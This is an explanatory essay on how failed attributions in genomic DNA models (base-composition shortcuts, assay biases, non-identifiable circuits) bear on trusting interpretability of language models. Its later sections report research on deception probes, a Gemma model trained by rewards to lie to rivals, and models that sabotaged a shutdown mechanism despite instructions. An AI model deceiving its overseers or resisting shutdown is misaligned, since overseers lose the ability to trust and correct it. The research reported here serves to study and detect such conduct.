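# What failed interpretations of genomic models teach about trusting attributions in language models

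## Genomic models, language models and how their predictions are explained

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Biologists use it on networks that predict laboratory measurements from DNA, hoping to learn which stretches of DNA control which genes. AI safety researchers use it on language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, hoping to learn whether they can rely on a model's good behaviour. Researchers in both fields often compute attributions, which are scores for how much one position in the input, or one component inside the network, contributed to an output.

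Attributions for genomic models have often looked convincing but turned out to reflect something other than gene regulation, such as the overall letter composition of the DNA or the chemical preferences of a laboratory enzyme. Biologists could discover this because they can change the DNA itself in the laboratory. Researchers who study language models rarely have such an outside check, so the genomic failures are worth understanding in detail.

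### How DNA controls genes

DNA is a long chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about three billion of them. A gene is a stretch that the cell copies into RNA, often as the template for a protein. A liver cell and a neuron carry the same genes and differ mainly in which ones are active, and how strongly. Much of the DNA that controls this activity lies outside the protein-coding stretches. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans also lies outside them.

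Transcription factors are proteins that bind DNA and raise or lower the activity of genes. Humans have an estimated 1,600 of them. Each tends to bind a short DNA pattern, called its motif, typically 6 to 20 letters long. Biologists usually write a motif as a position weight matrix, a table that gives each of the four DNA letters a weight at each position. A candidate site's score is the sum of the weights of its letters.

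A high motif score is weak evidence that a transcription factor binds at that site. Motifs are short and the genome is long, so matches turn up everywhere. Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) note in *ChromBPNet* that transcription factors occupy only a small fraction of these matches in any one cell type. Most DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, which keep many factors from binding. Some factors can bind wound DNA and open it, others need it to be open already, and factors also help or obstruct one another. Researchers have long disagreed about how much binding depends on the motif itself rather than on these surroundings. In *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026) studied 332 putative or poorly characterised factors and obtained motifs for 177. Motifs measured in the test tube were strongly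 enriched where the same factors bind in living cells, so the motif clearly influences binding to some extent.

Transcription factors regulate genes by binding to regulatory elements, which are stretches of DNA with several binding sites. These elements include promoters, which lie at the start of their genes, and enhancers, which can lie far away. Avsec and colleagues report, however, that 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer-gene pairs fit within a million letters of DNA.

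Genomic models learn from measurements of three main kinds:

- **DNA accessibility.** In ATAC-seq an enzyme called Tn5 inserts tags into whatever DNA it can reach; in DNase-seq the enzyme DNase I cuts it. Sequencing the resulting fragments and counting their ends along the genome gives a signal with peaks where the DNA is open. Both enzymes also favour certain letters, which distorts the signal.
- **Protein binding.** In ChIP-seq the experimenter fixes proteins to the DNA, pulls out one protein with an antibody and sequences the DNA attached to it. Every protein needs its own experiment, and good binding maps cover only a few kinds of cell.
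- **Gene expression.** RNA-seq counts the RNA copies of each gene. A related method, CAGE, counts where the copies start.

Each experiment yields a track, with one value per position or per small bin of the genome. A track shows where DNA is open or where a protein sits, but not which letters are responsible. Researchers hope that attributions will identify those letters.

### From sequence to predicted signal

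A sequence-to-function model is a network that predicts such tracks from DNA alone. Its input is "one-hot" encoded, which means each letter becomes four numbers, with a 1 marking the letter present and 0 for the other three. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). In most models, the early layers slide small pattern detectors along the encoded sequence, much as a biologist scans DNA with a position weight matrix, and later layers combine the matches over longer distances. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles the measured track.

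ChromBPNet, the model of Pampari and colleagues, is a small example. It takes 2,114 letters and predicts both the total number of fragment ends the experiment will find in the central thousand and how they will be distributed across individual positions. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes a million letters and predicts 5,930 human tracks at once. Its successor came out in November 2026. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues add a second input that specifies the tissue, cell type or cell state, because earlier models struggled to tell closely related cells apart.

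Researchers usually test these models by comparing predictions with measurements on whole chromosomes held out of training. Pampari and colleagues split the chromosomes into five groups and tested on each in turn. A first version of their model, without correction for enzyme preferences, predicted total counts in unseen peaks with a correlation of about 0.70 for ATAC-seq and 0.71 for DNase-seq. Across entire test chromosomes, the model ranked a randomly chosen peak above a randomly chosen background region 98% of the time. However, its average precision, which penalises false alarms much more heavily when true peaks are rare, was only 0.42 for ATAC-seq and 0.46 for DNase-seq.

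Testing a model on held-out chromosomes is a weaker test than it sounds. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, point out that similar sequences occur on different chromosomes, so information leaks from the training set into the test set. The test also uses only natural DNA, whereas people mostly want these models to predict the effect of changing a letter. Nor can we tell from a correlation of 0.70 which letters the model relied on to make its predictions.

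### Scoring the letters of a sequence

The most direct way to find out which letters matter to a model is to change them. In silico mutagenesis does this in the computer for every possible single-letter change. If f(x) is the prediction for sequence x, the score for putting letter b at position i is

Δ(i, b) = f(x with letter b at position i) − f(x).

A model might predict 4.0 for a stretch of DNA containing the seven letters TGACTCA, on the logarithmic scale that ChromBPNet uses for total counts. If changing the third letter from A to C lowered the prediction to 2.3, the score for that change would be 2.3 − 4.0 = −1.7, a predicted loss of more than four fifths of the fragment ends. The following table gives invented scores for all 21 possible single-letter changes to the seven letters.

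| Position | Original letter | to A | to C | to G | to T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.9 | | −1.2 |
| 2 | G | −1.6 | −1.8 | | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| 3 | A | | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| 4 | C | −0.5 | | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | T | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.7 | | −1.7 |
| 6 | C | −1.4 | | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 7 | A | | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Every change lowers the model's prediction, so the prediction depends on the whole pattern, but the middle letter matters little, and a G there would work almost as well as the C. Letters outside the motif would score near zero. Real results can look much like this. *DeepFun*, a paper on a model of the same name, reports such a scan around TGACTCAGCA, a motif of the transcription factor NFE2, and finds that changes to the motif lowered the predicted binding.

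The drawback is cost. Each change needs a fresh run of the model: 6,342 runs for ChromBPNet's input and about three million for AlphaGenome's. Gradient methods are cheaper, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all positions, that is, how fast the prediction would change with each input number. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

score(i) = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

With one-hot DNA the zeros drop out, and what remains is the gradient at the letter actually present. (A letter cannot change by an infinitesimal amount, and this introduces errors of its own.)

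Both approaches can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is also zero. Each input therefore gets a score of zero, although together they account for the entire output. A stretch of DNA with two copies of a motif would pose the same problem if either copy were enough on its own.

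Two further methods get round it by comparing the input with a reference, a neutral input that the researcher chooses. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference x⁰ to the actual input x and multiplies by the difference:

score(i) = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x⁰ and x.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes finite differences from the reference back through the layers in place of gradients, under the rule that the scores must add up to the total change:

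sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x⁰).

In the capped example, both methods give each input a score of 0.5 when the reference is all zeros, but the scores depend on the choice of reference. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible scores when they used either the average letter frequencies of the background or shuffled copies of the sequence as the reference.

All these methods explain one number at a time. If a model predicts a whole track, the researcher first has to reduce it to one number, and Nagai and colleagues warn that how the researcher does this can strongly affect the attributions.

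To get from thousands of individually scored sequences to a list of motifs, genomics researchers commonly use TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*. The program adds up the scores in a sliding window and keeps the windows whose totals stand out from a null distribution, such as one made from shuffled DNA. It widens each of these slightly on both sides to form a "seqlet". It then compares the seqlets, first roughly, by the short gapped patterns they share, and then more carefully, by aligning their score profiles. It groups similar seqlets into clusters and averages each cluster to produce a motif, which the researcher can look up in a database of known transcription factors. The motifs can only be as good as the scores, so if the scores reflect an enzyme's bias toward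 certain DNA letters, the program will return clear motifs that reflect the same bias.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. In between, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The layers consist of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Most of the tools that safety researchers use work on the activations.

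A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To build one that detects false statements, the researcher runs the model on many true and false sentences, records the activations h at some layer, and fits weights w and a constant c so that w·h + c is positive for the false ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information that correlates with falsehood, though the model may not use that information.

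Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of something the researcher already has in mind. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each of the model's activations accurately while combining as few "features" as possible from a large learned dictionary. People then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to genomic models, but Nagai and colleagues caution that individual features there often capture a fragment of a biological concept, or several concepts merged together.

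Other tools intervene in the model's computation. Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and records what the model does without it. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is writing, to see whether the output shifts accordingly. The direction might be the average difference between the model's activations on polite text and on rude text.

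Activation patching carries an activation over from one run of the model to another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", and finally repeats the Colosseum run with one component's activation replaced by the stored value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the shift by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome":

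effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the difference is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −3 in the Colosseum run and 0.5 after patching. The effect is then 3.5 / 7, so patching this component restores half of the lost preference for Paris. A full survey repeats the patching for every component. Attribution patching avoids this repetition by estimating the effects from gradients, but it is less accurate.

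Researchers use these interventions to look for circuits. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out a particular task, along with an account of what each piece does. Zhang and Nanda re-examine a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. This circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others, active at the last word, attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. Over 500 such sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name.

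The tools described so far differ in what they score. Genomics researchers normally use in silico mutagenesis, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to score positions in the input, and TF-MoDISco summarises those scores. Ablation, activation patching and attribution patching score internal components. Probes and sparse autoencoders describe what the activations contain, but they don't measure contribution without an added intervention, such as steering. A circuit is a hypothesis assembled from many of these results. The two fields use different tools more out of habit than for mathematical reasons. Gradients can score the tokens of a prompt as easily as the letters of a gene, and *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods already in use on genomic models.

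Safety researchers want explanations of this sort because behavioural tests can miss problems. Developers can test a model only on situations that somebody thought of, and a model that is honest only when the prompt looks like a test will produce the same test transcripts as one that is honest in general. If deception leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, a probe could flag it even where the text shows no sign of it, and ablation or steering could show whether the trace influences the answer. Researchers also hope to detect goals that a model acquired in training but that no test brings out. These uses all depend on the explanation being right. If developers believe that a probe responds to deception when it actually responds to the format of the prompt, it may miss the deception they built it to detect, and they would release the model with more confidence than if they had never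 had a probe.

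## What an attribution is supposed to be true of

Biologists who read an attribution map as a finding about gene regulation rely on three assumptions: the map describes the model correctly, the model fits the laboratory measurement, and the measurement reflects what happens in the cell. If any of these is wrong, the finding fails, but the map looks the same.

### One map, three ways to be wrong

Suppose a model predicts the ATAC-seq signal in liver cells. For one stretch of DNA, a gradient-times-input map gives the seven letters TGACTCA a total score of 1.7, with scores near zero everywhere else. A biologist would naturally infer that a transcription factor binds TGACTCA and opens the DNA there. To test this, the biologist scrambles the seven letters, first in the model's input and then in living cells. The table gives four invented outcomes, all on the same logarithmic scale.

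| Case | Map's score for TGACTCA | Fall in the model's prediction | Fall in the ATAC-seq signal | Fall in the DNA's actual openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link holds | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The map misdescribes the model | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model misfits the measurement | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| The measurement misrepresents the cell | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |

If the map misdescribes the model, the gradient at TGACTCA is steep but changing the letters does not change the prediction. Nagai and colleagues explain that this can happen because training rewards accurate predictions, not smooth ones, so the learned function can be jagged around a given sequence. Its gradients are then unstable even if the model predicts held-out data well.

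If the model misfits the measurement, it does depend on TGACTCA, but the cell doesn't. Perhaps TGACTCA often sits beside another site that does open the DNA, and the model learned the wrong one. The model still predicts correctly for the natural sequence and for held-out chromosomes, where the two sites also occur together, but it gets the effect of the change wrong.

If the measurement misrepresents the cell, scrambling the letters lowers the ATAC-seq signal only because the enzyme Tn5 inserts its tags more readily at TGACTCA, and the DNA stays as open as before. Nobody can observe the last column of the table directly. At best, a biologist can repeat the experiment with an assay that has different distortions, but Nagai and colleagues warn that many such distortions remain poorly characterised.

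Agreement with known biology does not show that an attribution map is right about the model. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) objects to an earlier evaluation that relied on this comparison for a cancer model, because a model can perform well while relying on other signals. If TGACTCA is a real binding site but the model predicts from something else, a map that highlights TGACTCA is wrong about the model even though it matches known biology.

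### Instrument and target

In genomics, biologists use models to study the cell, so they need attributions to be true of the cell. If a faithful attribution shows that a model relies on the overall proportions of A, C, G and T in a sequence, it fails for this purpose, because the biologist has learned something about the model but nothing about gene regulation.

In language-model interpretability, an attribution is supposed to be true of the model itself. If a faithful analysis shows that a model answers multiple-choice questions by picking the longest option, the analysis has succeeded, and it has found a defect the developers would want to know about.

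The choice of target can change which attribution is correct. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for Shapley values, which score a feature by revealing the input features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed. The score depends on how the calculation fills in the features not yet revealed. An interventional calculation fills them in independently of the revealed ones, while an observational calculation uses values that are likely given the revealed ones.

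Suppose two genes always have equal activity, both are currently 1 above average, and a model predicts twice the activity of gene 1 and ignores gene 2. The interventional scores are 2 for gene 1 and 0 for gene 2. In the observational calculation, revealing gene 2's activity also reveals gene 1's, so whichever gene is revealed first gets the full 2, and each gene's score averages to 1. The interventional scores are true to the model, while the observational scores are true to the data, in which either gene could be the cause.

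Chen and colleagues tested interventional and observational scores on two realistic tasks. In the first, they took a model of loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values. Replacing the features chosen by interventional scores lowered the predicted risk much further, so those scores would be more useful to someone the model had refused a loan. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational scores recovered more of the 40, but they did so by sharing credit among correlated genes. This gives a better list of candidate genes but doesn't show which ones the response depends on.

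*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model audit from scientific inference. An auditor checks a distrusted model against existing knowledge, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. The paper advises scientists to audit a model repeatedly before drawing conclusions from it, so finding a shortcut can help them fix the model even if the shortcut teaches them nothing about biology. It traces error to two sources, computing the explanation on limited data and using a trained model in place of the best possible predictor. Neither accounts for differences between the measurement and what happens in the cell, since even the best possible predictor of ATAC-seq data would reproduce the sequence preferences of Tn5, the enzyme used in the assay.

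### When a probe's label comes from outside the model

The difference between the fields is less clear for probes. Reporting that some direction in the activations predicts the model's next answer is a claim about the model alone, but saying that the model "represents deception" uses a word people define by a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so what counts as deception can't be determined from the activations. The claim then depends on a chain like the one in genomics, in which the probe's score has to track something in the activations, which has to track the labels in the training data, which have to track deception. The labels play the same role as the ATAC-seq track in genomics and can be distorted in the same way.

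*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight existing probes and found that developers had presented some as deception detectors, although their training labels were effectively labels for lying. An actor who recites a false line isn't deceiving anyone, but some deception probes raise false alarms on harmless falsehoods like this.

Deception may also be too varied for one label. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of contrasting instructions and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A single all-purpose probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved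 it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for that.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) ties the labels more closely to the model. One of its tests asks a model exam questions to elicit its beliefs, then pressures it to change its answers. The probe has to tell whether each new answer matches the elicited belief. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, one type of probe and a measure based on the model's own report both scored close to perfect. This is strong evidence that probes can detect when a model departs from an earlier answer. Whether that counts as deception depends on the definition, since a model that changes its answer under pressure may simply be following what looks like an instruction.

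So the length of the chain depends more on the claim than on the field. The chain is longer when a claim borrows a concept from outside the network, such as "enhancer" in genomics or "lie" in language, than when it only describes what the network computes.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions. Methods for explaining neural networks can go wrong like this too, even producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that has to answer a set of questions about the real network, such as what the output would be after a given ablation. Its error is

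L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The paper distinguishes four failure modes.

Estimation error means the explanation varies with the data sample, the random seed or the analyst's settings. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, included the stability of attributions among three things to measure in networks that predict a person's height from more than half a million genetic variants. For language models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which a circuit-finding method returned markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. More data and proper error bars help with estimation error.

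They don't help with misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Attribution maps usually give each letter one score and add the scores up. Suppose DNA opens by 2 units when two motifs are both present and not at all otherwise. The best least-squares additive rule predicts −0.5 with neither motif, 0.5 with either one and 1.5 with both, so it is wrong by 0.5 in every case.

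Linear probes have the same limitation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a language model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. If the activations held only the prescribed answer and the listener's identity, no weighted sum of the two could recover the secret, because the same answer means opposite things for the two listeners. (A linear probe did recover it in Jayabahu's models, so their activations held more than that.)

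Researchers sometimes measure one thing and report another. *What is an enhancer?* notes that experiments that delete or silence an enhancer usually measure whether a gene requires it, not whether it is enough to activate the gene. *Dead Salmons* reports that a probe on a small language model's input embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of places, before any layer had computed anything. Yet people often take a successful probe as evidence that the network computes the property being probed.

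The remaining failure mode is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, so the evidence can't determine which is right. Biologists know a mild form of this from position weight matrices. Adding 1 to all four weights at one position and subtracting 1 from all four at another leaves every score unchanged, because each sequence has exactly one letter at each position. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* calls such directions gauge freedoms and points out that differences along them cannot have biological meaning. The remedy is to adopt a convention, such as requiring the weights at each position to average zero, and *Gaugefixer* presents software for the problem. Gauge freedoms do little harm once people know about them, because the different versions make the same prediction for every sequence. Non-identifiability is more serious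 when the explanations make the same predictions only for the cases that someone has tested.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

*Dead Salmons* names underspecification as one of two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that there is too little evidence to tell the candidate explanations apart. It mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

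In Jayabahu's game, for example, the secret and the prescribed answer are always the same in conversations with an ally, so a "truth probe" trained only on those conversations is also a "prescribed-answer probe". In conversations with a rival the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other. Jayabahu tested this on a version of the language model Gemma-2-9B that had learned, through rewards, to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 as a truth detector, which means it ranked the examples almost perfectly backwards.

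A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information was therefore there, and the first probe's score of 0.006 was no evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. And because the prompt states the secret, the probe may only be reading a retained copy of it.

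Overdetermination means that several causes are present and each is enough on its own, like the two capped inputs in Shrikumar and colleagues' example. It mainly affects methods that intervene. *Dead Salmons* describes a similar case inside a network, where two components A and B both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied, and any rule that breaks the tie has to treat two identical components differently.

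Intervening on A and B separately distinguishes the circuits. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} matches the network in both tests.

Enhancers in cells can also back each other up. *Genome-wide Cas9-mediated screening of essential non-coding regulatory elements* reports experiments on clusters of three enhancers. Deleting one enhancer slowed the cells' growth moderately, deleting two generally slowed it more, and deleting all three impaired it strongly. In one cluster, the activity of the neighbouring enhancers stayed the same or rose after a single deletion. Deleting the enhancers only one at a time would therefore have underestimated the importance of each.

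*Dead Salmons* recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation to address underspecification, and asking more searching questions to address overdetermination. The division isn't strict, though, since Jayabahu's probe needed more varied data rather than a smaller class of probes.

The number of rival explanations can be enormous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

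Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. We think uniqueness still matters for safety, because developers want to know what a model will do in situations they haven't tested, and equally good explanations can predict different behavior there. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) adds some evidence that the competing explanations are not just different descriptions of one mechanism. It varied seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

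### What a claim about misalignment needs

How much a researcher has to rule out depends on the claim. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim about behaviour that people describe in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation.

A behavioural claim states that a model shows behaviour B at rate p in setting S, according to evaluator E. It needs a measurable definition of B, enough trials and a reliable way of scoring them. Even a claim of this kind can be hard to establish. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with different AI judges and slightly different threshold rules, the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

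A functional-impact claim adds that the behaviour has a harmful effect, for instance that a model's false answers mislead its users. Researchers have to show the effect in a plausible deployment setting and across different prompts and users. If the effect is on people, the evidence should normally include data from people, not just an AI judge's assessment.

A causal-mechanistic claim is about why a behaviour happens. Supporting it requires an intervention that changes the behaviour as predicted, along with tests of other explanations. Gupta and colleagues cite research on refusal as a good example, in which researchers found a direction in the activations of several models and removed it. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general ability tests stayed close to normal.

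These claims do not form a hierarchy, and a study can establish a narrow mechanism without showing that the mechanism causes any harm in practice. Readers go wrong when they take a behavioural result as a mechanistic one. In one study, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. A follow-up study attributed much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

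Probe accuracy alone does not support a claim about causal mechanism. A probe can still be useful when intervening on its direction fails, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it.

One objection is that such standards could delay action on catastrophic risks, much as calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, disclosure and further investigation. They would require mechanistic evidence only for uses such as a safety case, a developer's argument that a system is safe to deploy, when that argument must hold in unfamiliar conditions. By that standard, a developer who uses a deception probe to choose transcripts for human review needs it to rank them well, while one who cites the probe's failure to detect deception as proof that a model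 is honest needs every step of the inference to hold.

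## Shortcut features: base composition in DNA and format in prompts

A genomic model or a probe can learn a shortcut feature, an easy cue that correlates with the label in its training data, instead of the property its developers intended. Base composition, the proportions of the four letters in a sequence, is a well-known shortcut in DNA. The format of a prompt, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question, creates a similar problem.

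### How a shortcut forms

A hypothetical training set contains 1,000 stretches of DNA that a transcription factor binds and 1,000 that it doesn't. Every bound stretch contains the factor's motif, and no unbound stretch does. Of the bound stretches, 950 are also GC-rich, meaning that G and C make up a large share of their letters, compared with 50 of the unbound ones. A model that labels GC-rich stretches as bound and all others as unbound would therefore be right for 1,900 of the 2,000.

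Training changes the model in small steps. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, each example pushes on the model with a strength equal to the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. At the start the model predicts 0.5 for everything, so the total push towards a motif detector is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. But GC content is easier to pick up. Every letter carries some of the signal and almost any pattern detector responds to it, whereas a motif detector has to get six or more letters right together. Once the model predicts 0.95 for GC-rich stretches and 0.05 for the rest, the push towards the motif has fallen to

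950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95.

Half of this comes from 50 exceptional stretches. Real motifs are also far less reliable than the invented one, which further weakens the push to learn them. The model may still learn the motif eventually, but it can score 95% without it. Testing on held-out chromosomes won't reveal the problem, because bound DNA tends to be GC-rich there too.

### Composition and binding sites

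Zhou and colleagues audited how well attributions for genomic models find real binding sites. They chose two of their five transcription factors, SP1 and TBP, because base composition alone might predict where these proteins bind. SP1 binds in GC-rich regions, and TBP binds at promoters rich in A and T. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases with long, clear motifs, and GATA1 to test precision, because its motif is only about six letters long and often imperfect.

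For each factor, they treated ChIP-seq peaks as bound sequences and regions outside the peaks as unbound. They then trained three large genomic models of different designs, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), to tell the two apart, and held out chromosome 9 for testing. They scored the DNA letters with five methods, which were in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple additive model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the sequence. The categorical Jacobian measures how much a change at one position shifts the model's predictions at the others.

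Zhou and colleagues used UniBind, a database of experimentally supported binding sites, as the reference. In each bound test sequence with a UniBind site, they found the motif-length window with the highest total score and calculated how much of it overlapped the site. An overlap of 1 means the window lies exactly on the site. The table gives the results for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models.

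| Factor | Accuracy of NTv3 | Share of all sequences with a UniBind site | Overlap with the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95% | 41% | median above 0.5 for every method |
| GATA1 | 94% | 35% | medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4, near zero for the categorical Jacobian |
| MAX | 89% | 26% | medians 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87% | 11% | near zero for the vast majority of sequences |
| TBP | 85% | 5% | near zero for the vast majority of sequences |

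The attributions for SP1 and TBP did little better than a randomly placed window, which would also miss a short site most of the time. Yet the model classified most of these sequences correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that background composition confounds the explanations. Their deletion tests fit this reading, since removing the highest-scoring letters barely lowered the predictions for the two factors.

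The unbound sequences were matched to the bound ones for chromosome and length but not for GC content, so composition was available as a cue. However, the audit was not repeated with GC-matched sequences, and the low overlap could have other causes. If half the sequences are bound, a model that recognised every UniBind site and nothing else would classify only about 61% of the SP1 sequences and 55% of the TBP sequences correctly. NTv3 did much better, so it must have used something besides these sites. It could have used composition, weaker sites missing from UniBind, or the motifs of other factors that bind at the same promoters. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the attributions miss the known sites, but weaker evidence that composition is the reason.

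### Matching the background

The standard remedy, choosing unbound sequences that match the bound ones, is much older than the audit. *kmer-SVM*, a 2013 paper on a web server for finding predictive patterns in DNA, warned that GC content, length and the share of repetitive DNA could each become predictive if the two sets did not match. Its program picks a bound sequence at random and searches the same chromosome for a stretch that has matching values and overlaps no sequence already in use. It repeats this until the unbound set is large enough. A study of Alzheimer's disease, *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* (2024), matched GC content because models of open DNA were known to learn it.

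The problem is worse for models that have to work on many species. The GC content of bacterial genomes ranges from 16% to 77%, and *Negative dataset selection impacts machine learning-based predictors for multiple bacterial species promoters* (2025) reports that the choice of negative examples affects how evenly promoter predictors perform across species.

An easier way to match composition is to shuffle the letters of each bound sequence, which preserves its composition exactly but destroys most of its motifs. Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020), in *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, compared shuffled negatives with GC-matched stretches of real genome. They trained two types of model on open DNA from five human cell lines and tested them on three tasks: recognising open DNA on a held-out chromosome, recognising regions open in only one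 of the cell lines, and predicting how strongly more than 2,000 candidate liver enhancers activate a gene.

Models trained on heavily shuffled negatives did significantly better on the held-out chromosome and worse on the two harder tasks. Krützfeldt and colleagues suggest that these models learned to recognise artificial DNA. Shuffling removed the composition shortcut but created a new one, since natural DNA has many regularities that a shuffled sequence lacks. The new shortcut improved scores on the held-out chromosome because the negatives in that test were shuffled too.

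Matching GC content also removes some real biological signal. Some of the link between GC content and open DNA comes from the laboratory, where GC-rich fragments are easier to recover, but some is biological, because composition affects how readily DNA winds around nucleosomes. A model trained on matched data can't learn either part. Matching therefore makes sense for finding motifs, but less sense for getting the best possible predictions.

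Even with GC-matched backgrounds, a model's output can follow the local DNA letters too closely. In *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, Cakmakci and Li (2026) trained a second network to identify hidden DNA letters from a track. It identified about 50% of the letters from a measured ATAC-seq track alone, compared with 25% by chance, and about 68% to 72% from a track that AlphaGenome or the smaller model BPNet had predicted for the same DNA. When the network was also given most of the surrounding DNA, its accuracy was about 68% with the measured track and at least 99% with the predicted ones.

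Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a prediction is an exact function of the sequence, while a measurement also contains noise unrelated to the sequence. It is more worrying that the DNA could be inferred from the predicted tracks almost as well outside peaks, and even for shuffled sequences, where little regulatory information can remain. In measured ATAC-seq data, the DNA was easier to infer inside peaks than outside. Cakmakci and Li's comparison shows that the models' predicted profiles contain detailed information about the local sequence whether or not it regulates anything, which the standard measure of profile accuracy did not reveal. The comparison does not identify which features the models rely on.

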